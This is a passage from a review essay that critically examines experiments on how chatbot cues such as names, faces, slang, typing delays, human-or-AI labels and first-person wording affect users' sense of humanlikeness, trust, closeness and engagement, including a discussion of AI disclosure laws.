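The most humanlike version scored higher than the least humanlike one on seven of ten items about human qualities. There was no significant effect on ratings of intelligence, competence or consciousness. A ceiling effect may explain the result for intelligence, since 90% of people in the first study had rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat intelligent. That explanation is less convincing for consciousness, where the figure was 75%, although that is also high.

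Trust did not rise with humanlikeness. The researchers measured trust partly with a game in which each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The game tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. People who trusted the chatbot to share would be expected to send more.

Participants sent the most humanlike version almost as much as the least humanlike one. The difference was about 0.002 standard deviations, and the reported test implies a 90% interval from about −0.09 to 0.10, which is unusually precise for a null result on chatbot cues. By the logic of an equivalence test, this narrowly rules out any effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

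It is less clear what the game measured. Participants read that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, and an AI with that goal would return nothing. Anyone who took this literally had a reason to keep all the points, whether the chatbot was Alex or a robot. The result is therefore better evidence about generosity towards an openly selfish partner than about whether people would believe Alex's advice on a rash or a tax return. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either, which makes the finding more credible. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether an AI seems competent and aligned with the user's goals, and their cues had not made it seem more competent.

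People who rated the chatbot as more humanlike tended to trust it more. But this is a correlation within the experiment, and people who already trusted the chatbot may have rated it more generously on everything.

Engagement did increase, but it isn't clear whether people sent more messages or longer ones. According to the paper's text, they sent more messages to the most humanlike version, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, but the paper's engagement chart shows message length. Length fits the researchers' explanation better, since they found that the humanlike version wrote more and that people wrote more in return. If that explains the increase, anthropomorphism may have had little to do with it, and a chatbot with a robot emoji might have had the same effect if it had written as much.

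The averages may hide differences between countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that humanlike design made the chatbot seem more humanlike in all six countries, but its other effects varied. In Brazil, people with a more humanlike chatbot said they were more inclined to use it again, engaged more during the chat, saw it more as a friend and reported more trust. In Japan, the version that combined humanlike design with factual talk made people less inclined to use the chatbot again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting than the version with neither.

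The Japanese result resembles the fifth pattern, in which a cue backfires. A chatbot that has a human name and face and uses casual slang, but sticks to the facts, might seem insincere, much as emoji seemed to when Seeger and colleagues used them without other cues. This explanation would also fit Go and Sundar's finding that an avatar disappoints people when the agent behind it is unresponsive.

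But it would be unwise to design a product for Japan on this basis. Each country had only about 100 people per version, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.40 standard deviations. With so few people, a difference has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant, so the significant differences are probably overestimates. The study also allowed 162 possible comparisons, because it had nine measures of engagement and trust, six countries, and three versions to compare with the baseline. About eight of these would be significant by chance if the cues did nothing.

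The researchers label these country analyses exploratory. They planned the study in advance, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering the plan before they collected the data. To claim that culture changes a cue's effect, they would also need to test the difference between countries directly. The Brazilian and Japanese findings aren't well suited to such a test, because the Japanese finding concerns the design cues without sociable talk, while the Brazilian one concerns humanlike design more generally.

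### Avatar, name and tone taken separately

The GPT-4o experiment changed Alex's name, face and slang together, so it can't isolate the effect of the name. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) varied three cues separately in eight versions of a chatbot. Their 1,256 participants, more than 90% of them in the United States, asked the chatbot how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. It had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was named "David" or "bot#156", and was either friendly, with small talk, or distant and procedural. This third factor also included nonverbal signals, such as the dots that appear while a chatbot prepares its answer.

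Reani and colleagues probably did not test an LLM. They present the study as relevant to LLM assistants, but they describe their chatbot as a "simulated AI agent" and name no model. A window beside the chat suggested what participants could type at each step. The scenario and interface come from *Convincing or Odd* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an experiment that appeared before ChatGPT. It is safest to treat the results as evidence about how today's users respond to cues in a guided, possibly scripted chatbot.

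The table shows humanlikeness ratings on a seven-point scale with each cue in its machine-like and humanlike form, averaged over the other two cues.

| Cue | Machine-like form | Humanlike form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and waiting signals | 3.71 | 4.00 | 0.290 |
| Avatar | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.204 |
| Name | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.007 |

The tone had a clear but small effect of 0.18 standard deviations. The photo's effect was borderline significant after a correction for testing three cues. The name had no measurable effect, and the spread of the ratings implies a 90% interval of about −0.15 to 0.16 points for it. The standard suggested earlier for a negligible effect, a quarter of Emma's lead over ChatBotX, is 0.29 points. The name's whole interval is within that limit, so by that standard calling a chatbot David makes a negligible difference. The photo's interval, roughly 0.05 to 0.35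 points, extends past the limit, so the experiment leaves open whether a photo matters.

I think the slang and emoji probably produced most of Alex's gain on GPT-4o, with the name contributing little, but I base this only on analogy with David. The analogy is limited because an LLM's ordinary manner is already closer to David's friendly version than to the procedural one.

The effects of the three cues may also depend on each other. The fully humanlike version scored 0.57 points above the fully machine-like one, and 0.65 points above a version with the photo and the name David but a machine-like tone. So when the tone was machine-like, adding the photo and name changed the rating by only 0.57 − 0.65 = −0.08 points. Averaged over both tones, their joint effect in the table is about 0.21 points. If the eight groups were about equal in size, the photo and name must then have added about 0.50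 points when the tone was friendly. The interaction contrast, which is the difference between the friendly-tone and machine-like-tone effects, is roughly +0.58 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.1.

This would be the fourth pattern, in which better conversation makes a cue more effective, but the calculation probably exaggerates it. Reani and colleagues report those two differences because they were the only significant ones among 28 possible pairs, and the largest differences in a set tend to be partly due to chance.

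In 2022, Bao and colleagues found that the name and the tone both affected humanlikeness, while the avatar mattered less than they had expected. They also reported a "compensation effect" between the tone and the other two cues, which suggests that a friendly tone could make up for a missing name or face. In a study with the same design four years later, the name had no effect, the avatar had a small one, and the cues seemed to strengthen each other. Li and colleagues found that humanlike wording made a portrait redundant, and on GPT-4o the contrast was close to zero. Because these experiments produced negative, zero and positive results, there is no good basis yet for predicting how the tone of a conversation changes the effect of a face or a name.

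The experiments agree more on trust. None of Reani's three cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence, or on affective trust, which rests on the adviser's apparent warmth and goodwill. As with GPT-4o, people who found the chatbot more humanlike did trust it more, and the correlation with affective trust was strong, at 0.59.

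Reani and colleagues infer that cues affect trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more humanlike, but their data can't settle this. In their model, each extra point of humanlikeness goes with 0.40 points more affective trust. If that link were causal, the friendly tone should have raised affective trust by about 0.12 points (0.29 × 0.40), and an experiment of this size would detect such a small gain a little less than half the time. The absence of a direct effect is therefore compatible with their account, but equally with the simpler one that people who like a chatbot rate it highly on every question.

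### Delays and visible typing

LLMs have changed the typing delay more than any other surface cue. The delay was always artificial on scripted chatbots. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) summarizes the older findings that people preferred a short delay to a long one or none because it seemed more realistic, and that a typing indicator increased social presence for novice users. An LLM needs time to generate its answer anyway, and chat windows usually display the text as it arrives, so users see delays that nobody designed as a humanlike cue.

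Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested response delays on live GPT-4o. The 240 participants, all in the United States, used it for three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone.

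People rated answers that arrived after 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those that arrived after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11), although the same model wrote all of them. They also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay had no significant effect on trust or on how many prompts people wrote, but with about 80 people per delay, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on either.

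Tan and colleagues did not ask how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so a higher rating for thoughtfulness is only indirect evidence of anthropomorphism. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 interpreted it as the AI "thinking", which could describe a person, or "processing", which fits a machine. Some LLM products offer a slower mode that reasons more before answering, so people who know this have a sensible, non-social reason to expect a better answer after a longer wait. The delay also would not have made GPT-4o look like a human typist, because after the delay its text appeared at about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, far faster than anyone types.

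Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, tried to imitate human typing. They gave a live but older LLM, a version of GPT-3.5, three typing styles. One chatbot typed its replies quickly and without pauses. The second hesitated between words and letters. The third also hesitated, and it deleted words, corrected typos and replaced a word with a synonym while the user watched. Participants discussed their hobbies with each chatbot in turn, for up to five messages, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program.

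On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, Zhou and Hu's plain chatbot averaged 2.5, the hesitant one 1.7 and the self-editing one 2.9. Six participants liked the self-editing chatbot best, three the plain one and two the hesitant one. Zhou and Hu had complete data from only 11 of the 20 people they recruited, and the differences between the self-editing and plain chatbots were not significant. The self-editing chatbot also hesitated, so the experiment can't show what self-editing does alone.

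The chatbots' conversation was poor as well. Zhou and Hu limited the length of the replies, and the model seems to have lost track of earlier messages. Participants complained that the hesitant chatbot repeated itself and didn't follow the topic, problems unrelated to how it typed. In such a poor conversation, participants may have interpreted a pause as slowness instead of thought.

Participants interpreted the same cue differently. One thought the self-editing chatbot was trying to mimic human behaviour and found this somewhat "creepy". Another took the visible corrections for a technical flaw and advised the designers to hide the model's "intermediate output". *Mitigating Response Delays* also mentions an older experiment in which a person secretly operated the chatbot and typos made it seem less human. Correcting the typos might avoid that effect, but eleven participants are too few to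 tell.

Zhou and Hu's chat logs support one finding from the larger GPT-4o study. Each additional word from the chatbot was associated with about 0.67 additional words from the user. This is consistent with people writing more to a chatbot that writes more, whatever its typing style, though talkative users may also have drawn longer replies from the model.

What a chatbot does while the user waits for a reply may matter as much as the length of the wait. In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people visited a virtual café and talked to an animated character that ran on a live LLM and took about two seconds to answer. They rated the character as more humanlike when it tapped its fingers or looked around during the wait (3.8 out of 5) than when a loading spinner appeared above its head (3.0). It scored 3.3 with no signal, which was not reliably different from either of the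 other scores.

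## Does it matter what users are told they are talking to?

A source label, if users believe it, tells them who is talking, whereas a name or portrait only hints at it. One might therefore expect labels to have stronger effects than the other surface cues.

In some experiments, researchers vary whether they tell participants that their partner is a human or an AI. In others, all participants know that the partner is an AI, and researchers vary what they say about its motives, for example that it cares about users or tries to manipulate them.

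### Closeness to a "human" and to an "AI"

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied 492 university students in Germany. They used a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions meant to make them feel close quickly. Each participant typed an answer and then read the partner's answer to the same question. Participants answered three warm-up questions, about their name and age, their home, and their studies, and then eight more that were either small talk or "deep talk", such as describing one's most treasured memory.

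Kleinert and colleagues had collected all the answers beforehand, so participants had no live partner. Six students had written some of the answers in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, had generated the rest in the role of six invented students. To make the exchange seem live, the program kept participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds and delayed some replies by 3 to 10 seconds.

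The test of the label involved 334 of the participants and used only deep talk. Half expected a human and half expected an AI. Within each half, some read the students' answers and others read PaLM 2's. Afterwards, they showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost fully overlapping.

People who expected an AI felt less close to their partner (average 3.72) than those who expected a human (4.17). The difference, about 0.24 standard deviations, is small but statistically significant.

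| Who wrote the answers | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.85 | about 3.70 | about −0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.74 | about −0.74 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages that Kleinert and colleagues report. They seem to support the paper's full title, which ends "but only when labelled as human". PaLM 2's answers created 0.63 points more closeness than the students' answers among people who expected a human, but only 0.04 points more among people who expected an AI.

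But "only" implies that PaLM 2's lead depended on the label, and that interaction was not significant (p = 0.155). The lead was about 0.6 points larger under the human label than under the AI label, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4. Among people who expected an AI, PaLM 2's lead could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6 points, so it may have been nearly as large as under the human label. The data support a more modest title, saying that PaLM 2's answers created more closeness when participants thought a person had written them, but they leave it unclear whether the AI label removes that advantage.

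PaLM 2 outperformed the students only in deep talk. In small talk, where everyone expected a human, the students' answers did slightly better than PaLM 2's (4.33 against 3.82), though not significantly. Kleinert and colleagues attribute PaLM 2's success in deep talk to self-disclosure, which they measured by counting words about oneself, emotions and other people. Such words made up about 38% of PaLM 2's answers and 32% of the students'. However, the students were asked to spend no more than 90 seconds on each question and were not asked to make a stranger feel close. PaLM 2's answers also described an invented student, so they revealed no real person's secrets.

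### How the AI label lowered closeness

Closeness still grew among people who expected an AI. They also chose a pair of circles after the warm-up questions, and their average rose by 1.03 points from then to the end, compared with 1.21 points for people who expected a human.

These figures imply that the two groups already differed by about 0.27 points before the deep questions began, more than half of the final gap of 0.45. The remaining 0.18 points is the difference in how much closeness grew, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.45. The AI label may therefore have lowered people's initial closeness and done little to slow its growth. Kleinert and colleagues based their main analysis on the final scores because people's initial attitude to an AI was part of what they wanted to study. That is reasonable, but their main result doesn't show what happened during the conversation.

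Closeness rose by about one point in every group, whether the exchange was small talk or deep talk, but no group answered the closeness question twice without an exchange in between. Some of the rise may come from spending a quarter of an hour on the task, which weakens the rise as evidence of a bond.

The label also affected how much people wrote. Those who expected an AI wrote about 182 words in total, against 198 for those who expected a human, although the share of self-disclosing words was the same. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that participants were less motivated to engage with an AI. People who wrote more also felt closer, but even if writing more causes closeness, the difference in length would explain only about a quarter of the label's effect. The gap in length was about 0.25 standard deviations and the correlation between length and closeness was 0.26, so length would account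 for a difference in closeness of about 0.065 standard deviations.

Another explanation is that the AI label made the answers false. Under either label, the partner had a name, an age of 25, a home and a field of study, and described treasured memories. A person would be confiding these details but an AI would be making them up, so participants may have felt less close to the AI because its life story was invented. An AI that talked openly as an AI might lose less closeness when labelled as one, or it might create less closeness to begin with.

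### A dating experiment with no significant effect

Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, found no significant effect of a similar label. They told people in Germany and Canada that a new matchmaking algorithm would find them a partner. Participants answered ten personal questions and then read a match's answers to the same questions, as in a dating profile. Some were told that the match was a human and others that it was an AI, but ChatGPT 3.5 had written all the matches' answers.

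On a seven-picture version of the circles scale, the 136 people whose match was labeled human averaged 4.11, and the 171 whose match was labeled AI averaged 3.85. Interest in friendship, love or sex with the match also differed little (3.17 against 3.00 out of 5). Szczuka and colleagues conclude that the label did not matter and that people responded to the quality and humanlikeness of the answers.

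This conclusion depends on a statistical adjustment that is hard to defend. The analysis compared people who liked the answers equally well, because liking was the best predictor of closeness. But participants rated the answers after learning who had supposedly written them, and the label seems to have influenced those ratings. Holding liking constant therefore removed the most obvious way the label could affect closeness. Identical answers had an average liking score of 5.39 under the human label and 5.09 under the AI label, a significant difference given the reported spread of scores. Each extra point of liking went with about one extra point of closeness, so the lower liking could account for a loss of about 0.30 points of closeness, more than the whole gap of 0.26.

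Without the adjustment, the difference in closeness is about 0.16 standard deviations. It is still not significant, but its 95% interval, about −0.06 to 0.39, includes the effect that Kleinert and colleagues found. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.24 standard deviations only a little more than half the time.

The exclusions may also have exaggerated the label's effect. Szczuka and colleagues recruited 543 people and removed 192 who gave the wrong answer when asked whether their match was a human or an AI. If the two groups were about equal at the start, the human-labelled group lost about half its members and the AI-labelled group more than a third. People who found the answers artificial were probably more likely to be removed from the human-labelled group, and people who found them lifelike from the AI-labelled group. Even the gap of 0.16 may therefore be an overestimate.

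The human label did clearly raise ratings of humanlikeness, by about 0.38 standard deviations for the same answers. This is more than twice the effect of the design cues that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, though the exclusions probably inflated this figure too. Participants may also have rated answers as less humanlike simply because they were told that a machine wrote them, without experiencing the text any differently.

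### Empathy and advice

The evidence that an AI label lowers ratings is stronger for emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, Hebrew University, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human rather than an AI had written them. The more participants believed that a person had used AI to edit a message labelled as human, the less empathic they found it.

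People can rate a reply lower because it is labelled as AI and still rate its text highly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people wrote about a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI, labelled truthfully or falsely. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but replies labelled as human did better than replies labelled as AI. Whether an honestly labelled AI reply does better than an honestly labelled human one therefore depends on whether the benefit of its wording is larger than the harm from its label.

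Wenger and colleagues examined whether people would choose a sympathetic reply from an AI over one from a human. In three of their four studies, participants imagined events such as a father's death and picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". Each card held a reply that came from the source named on its deck, and the AI was GPT-4o. In the fourth study, participants described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them. Across the studies, 691 people chose the human source between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard.

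The AI's lead depended on which human replies it was compared with. It was almost 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the human replies came from five student assistants, who had each written 40 of them. It was about 0.2 points against replies that earlier researchers had selected for their quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth study, where each human reply came from a different online worker, it was about 0.26 points.

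Participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone might have picked the AI for a minor injury and a human for a bereavement, and a good reply to a bereavement is harder to write. The preference was also mild, at about 58 to 42. With 16 or 20 choices to make, many people probably tried both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the figure towards 50%. Still, a label can put people off starting a conversation they would have liked, and their choices can show this effect when ratings can't.

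People also rate medical advice lower when they are told it came from an AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people short exchanges between a patient and an online adviser. ChatGPT had drafted the advice and a doctor had corrected it, but participants were told that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Only the last label was true. In the first of two experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and empathy by 0.27. In the second, it lowered willingness to follow the advice by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Naming a doctor alongside the AI did not help.

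The label had no detectable effect on how easy the advice was to understand. With about 400 people per group, the second experiment was large enough to rule out an effect much larger than 0.19 standard deviations, so participants didn't simply rate the AI lower on every measure. They were also equally interested in trying the service, with about 19% of both the "doctor" and "AI" groups saving a link to it. However, saving a link required no commitment, and nobody in the study had a medical problem at stake.

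Labels can also change how much people say about themselves. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults chatted with two identical scripted chatbots about topics such as health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, found the conversation with him more comforting and attributed more of a mind to him. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and their ratings of the two chatbots' trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

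Most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban infers that the introduction changed their behaviour whether or not they believed it. That would fit the idea that people respond to social cues mindlessly, but a participant who suspects a chatbot may still see one chance in five that a research assistant is reading, which is a good reason to answer properly. Each participant also met both chatbots and could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The name changed along with the label, though the weak effect of "David" in the experiment by Reani and colleagues suggests that "Sam" contributed little. With only 22 participants, the study is best treated as support for the finding by Kleinert and colleagues that people write more to a partner they think is human.

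### Task, stakes or sample size?

These experiments mostly agree about the effect of an AI label when their results are put on the same scale. The label reduced closeness by about 0.24 standard deviations in the Fast Friends experiment. The reduction was about 0.16 in the dating experiment before adjustment, and 0.2 to 0.3 on most ratings of medical advice. Each estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be about the same in all three. The dating study's null result therefore mainly reflects its sample size and the adjustment for liking, and doesn't show that labels are irrelevant to dating.

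The effect of an AI label may still depend on the task. The label gives people a reason to doubt that the writer feels anything or can be held responsible for the advice, but it doesn't make a sentence harder to read. This would explain why the label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability in the medical experiments but not ratings of comprehensibility. If so, the effect should be small in a chat about recipes and large in a chat about grief, but none of these experiments compared two such tasks under the same pair of labels.

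Stakes are an even less certain explanation. The largest effect was on willingness to follow medical advice, where a mistake could be harmful, but it was only slightly larger than the others, and participants were imagining themselves in someone else's position. A proper test would compare responses to the same advice, under the same labels, for a trivial complaint and a serious one.

In all these experiments, the replies did not depend on what the participant wrote. Kleinert and colleagues and Szczuka and colleagues used answers written in advance, the medical exchanges were fixed, and Sam followed a script. This ensured that only the label differed between the groups. But a live LLM would have received shorter messages from people who expected an AI, and might have given them shorter or less personal replies. The label's total effect on a real conversation could therefore be larger than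 any of these experiments could detect.

### Caring, manipulative or without motives

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, used live chatbots and varied what people were told about the chatbot's motives. The 310 participants tried an AI companion for mental health support and judged whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, a third read that the AI had no motives, a third that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it was manipulative. In each group, about half talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA.

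This is one of the few experiments to test the same cue on a clumsy chatbot and a fluent one. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | GPT-3, no motives | GPT-3, manipulative | GPT-3, caring | ELIZA, no motives | ELIZA, manipulative | ELIZA, caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
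| Would recommend to a friend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Seemed human | 3.22 | 3.31 | 3.98 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.26 |

With GPT-3, the description significantly changed how users rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, empathy, and quality of mental health advice, and how willing they were to recommend it. The caring description accounted for most of these differences. It also made the chatbot seem somewhat more human, but that difference was not statistically significant.

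The paper's supplementary data show that the description had no significant effect on any rating of ELIZA itself. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* also reports no effect for ELIZA, while MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports only that the effect was stronger with GPT-3. Frustration with the task did differ. People who expected a caring ELIZA reported the most (14.4 on a 20-point scale) and people who expected a manipulative one the least (11.4). This may be another case of a cue that backfires by raising expectations, but it is one of many comparisons and could be due to chance.

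The description affected trust more with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. With GPT-3, trust ratings were 1.32 points higher under the caring description than under the manipulative one, while with ELIZA they were 0.19 points lower. The difference between these effects was 1.51 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.4. The evidence is weaker for empathy, where the caring description raised ratings over the neutral one by 1.09 points with GPT-3 and 0.47 with ELIZA, but the interval for the difference between these effects includes zero.

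ELIZA's ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale. A warning about manipulation could hardly lower its trust rating, which was already below 2. The rating had plenty of room to rise, but the caring description didn't raise it. The trust result is therefore fairly good evidence for the fourth pattern, in which fluent conversation makes a cue more effective.

The likely reason is that ELIZA's behaviour contradicted the description. After the conversation, participants said what they thought the chatbot's motives were. Going by the statistics in the supplement, about 80 of the 160 GPT-3 users thought it had caring motives, but only about 15 of the 150 ELIZA users did, although more than 50 had read that it cared. MIT News reports that 88% of people who received the caring description believed it, which can't be true of the ELIZA users. The few who found ELIZA caring rated its empathy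 at 3.40, about twice as high as everyone else did. So users who believed the chatbot cared gave higher ratings to both chatbots, but the description rarely led users to believe this unless the chatbot behaved as described.

In the GPT-3 study, fewer than half of those who read that the AI was manipulative believed it, according to MIT News. One of the researchers, Ruby Liu, suggests that the warning led people to form their own opinion. The caring description may add less to current models, which are much more fluent than GPT-3 and already warm in their usual manner. Users may conclude that such a chatbot cares without reading that it does.

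### The feedback loop

A label can influence a conversation with an LLM in a way that isn't possible with prewritten answers, because an LLM generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the user's own messages. A user who expects a caring listener may write openly and warmly. The model's reply is then likely to be warm as well, which the user takes as confirmation that it cares. A suspicious user may write curt or hostile messages, get a defensive reply, and become more suspicious. Pataranutaporn calls AI "a mirror" for this reason.

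Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for this loop using two programs that score how positive or negative a text's wording is. They tested whether the scores of the user's and the chatbot's messages rose or fell during the conversation.

The evidence is stronger for a downward loop than for an upward one. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative over time, according to both programs. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive according to one program, but the trend narrowly missed significance according to the other. The users' messages showed no upward trend in either program, although Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI is caring "become more positive toward it". These users may have been more positive from the start.

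With ELIZA, neither side's tone changed significantly among people who thought it was caring or manipulative. This fits the explanation, because ELIZA follows scripts and can do little to adjust its tone. The only significant trend was a slight decline in the tone of messages from users who thought it had no motives, and only one of the two programs detected it.

However, the downward trend with GPT-3 is weak evidence of cause and effect. The analysis grouped people by what they believed after the conversation, not by the description they had been assigned, so a bad conversation could have convinced a user that the chatbot was manipulative. Only 16 GPT-3 users believed this, and the analysis appears to treat their roughly 400 messages as independent, which exaggerates the statistical certainty. The change was also small, about a tenth of a point over a typical conversation on a scale from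 −1 to 1.

A stronger test would track the tone of users' messages under each assigned description and add a group in which the model receives a neutral rewording of each message. If the description had a smaller effect in that group, the difference would show how much of the effect depends on what users write. The same test would be worth running for human-or-AI labels, since people write shorter answers to an "AI", and those answers could start a similar feedback loop.

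### Disclosure laws

Some laws now require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which set August 2026 as the start date, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless that is already obvious. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The experiments suggest that such notices will make people feel slightly less close to a chatbot and somewhat less willing to rely on its advice, but will not prevent attachment, since closeness grew even among people who expected an AI from the start. Disclosure is therefore better justified as a protection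 against deception than as a way to keep users at a distance. None of these experiments tested repeated reminders, or a notice that arrives after a user has become attached. Both provisions concern whether users know the chatbot is an AI, so a company can comply and still describe it as caring. That description raised GPT-3's empathy rating by about 0.6 standard deviations among people who all knew it was an AI.

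## What do first-person speech and emotional phrasing add to a fluent model?

The wording of a chatbot's replies can prompt anthropomorphism too, whether through a single "I" or through sympathy, praise and small talk.

### "I" and "the system"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested a small change in wording. They had 2,165 adults in the United States use what looked like an LLM, although the researchers had prepared every answer beforehand. Participants clicked a button to ask 20 set questions, such as the usual dose of a drug or the location of the world's tallest tree. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard them in a synthetic female voice.

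The pronoun "I" had no significant effect on anthropomorphism, which Cohn and colleagues measured with five ratings, including realism and awareness. The voice raised anthropomorphism by about 0.17 standard deviations, as implied by the reported test. With this many participants, a difference of about 0.08 would have been significant, so the measured effect of "I" was at most half that of the voice. This fits Lombard and Xu's ranking of a human-sounding voice above wording. Even so, the voice raised anthropomorphism no more than the whole set of design cues did for GPT-4o in the six-country study.

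Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system overall, but the cues did affect trust in individual answers. People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, but they saw no less risk in relying on them and were no less inclined to check them elsewhere. Using "I" had no general effect on these ratings, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier.

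Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may make a detailed answer about a drug sound like an expert's and an answer about careers sound like an opinion. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Their statistical model measured how much the effect of "I" on each topic differed from its average effect. These differences must add up to zero, so a positive difference for medication requires a negative one for at least one other topic. Each topic also had only four questions, so a quirk of one or two could affect the result. The risk rating is also odd, because it asked how risky a wrong answer would be, and using "I" doesn't change the harm from a wrong antibiotic dose.

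The researchers advise designers to consider alternatives to "I", partly because it increased trust in the medication answers. By the same reasoning, designers would also have to keep "I" for career advice. A safer conclusion seems to be that one pronoun in a stock opening has very little effect. Cohn and colleagues note that participants saw that opening 20 times and may have stopped reading it. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 1,530 American adults of four generations. The voice had an effect, but "I" had no across-the-board effect.

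First-person pronouns may matter more when a chatbot describes its own knowledge. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional LLM-based search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it and agreed with its answers less often. According to a summary in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025), the impersonal "It's not clear, but..." did not seem to affect their confidence.

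However, the two phrases also differ in meaning. "I'm not sure" implies that this search engine lacks the answer, whereas "It's not clear" suggests that nobody has it. Only the first gives users a good reason to look elsewhere, and they can see that without thinking of the search engine as a person.

### Friendlier wording for the same facts

Kellij and Kerstholt changed the style of whole replies. They showed 606 people a two-minute video of an emergency responder questioning a chatbot about a burning building. The humanlike chatbot wrote full sentences with remarks such as "Good question!" and described the smoke as "hard to ignore". The machine-like chatbot gave the same facts in notes such as "Building structure: Four floors". Both versions opened with the same friendly greeting, in which the chatbot called itself "I", so the experiment tested what friendlier wording adds to a chatbot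 that already uses the first person.

The humanlike wording raised ratings of humanlikeness from 2.86 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Trust hardly changed, averaging 4.84 out of 7 with humanlike wording and 4.81 with machine-like wording across the three versions of the instructions about reliability. Based on the spread of the ratings, the 90% interval for the difference in trust is roughly −0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations, which rules out all but a small effect.

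People also remembered slightly less from the humanlike version, scoring 5.2 on questions about the fire against 5.4 for the machine-like one. Kellij and Kerstholt suggest that the machine-like notes might seem more authoritative, or might be easier to remember because they contain fewer words. The second explanation is simpler and doesn't involve anthropomorphism, but it doesn't explain why the difference appeared mainly among people who had read that the chatbot was only about 75% reliable. With humanlike wording, the average score was 5.6 without this warning and about 4.9 with it, while with machine-like wording the warning made no significant difference. The researchers had not predicted this and call for a replication.

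The participants watched someone else's emergency, which may have weakened any effect on trust. Pleasantries are also unlikely to help in an emergency, since "Good question!" gives a responder no information about the fire and could have followed any of the questions.

### Warmth, competence and empathy in live replies

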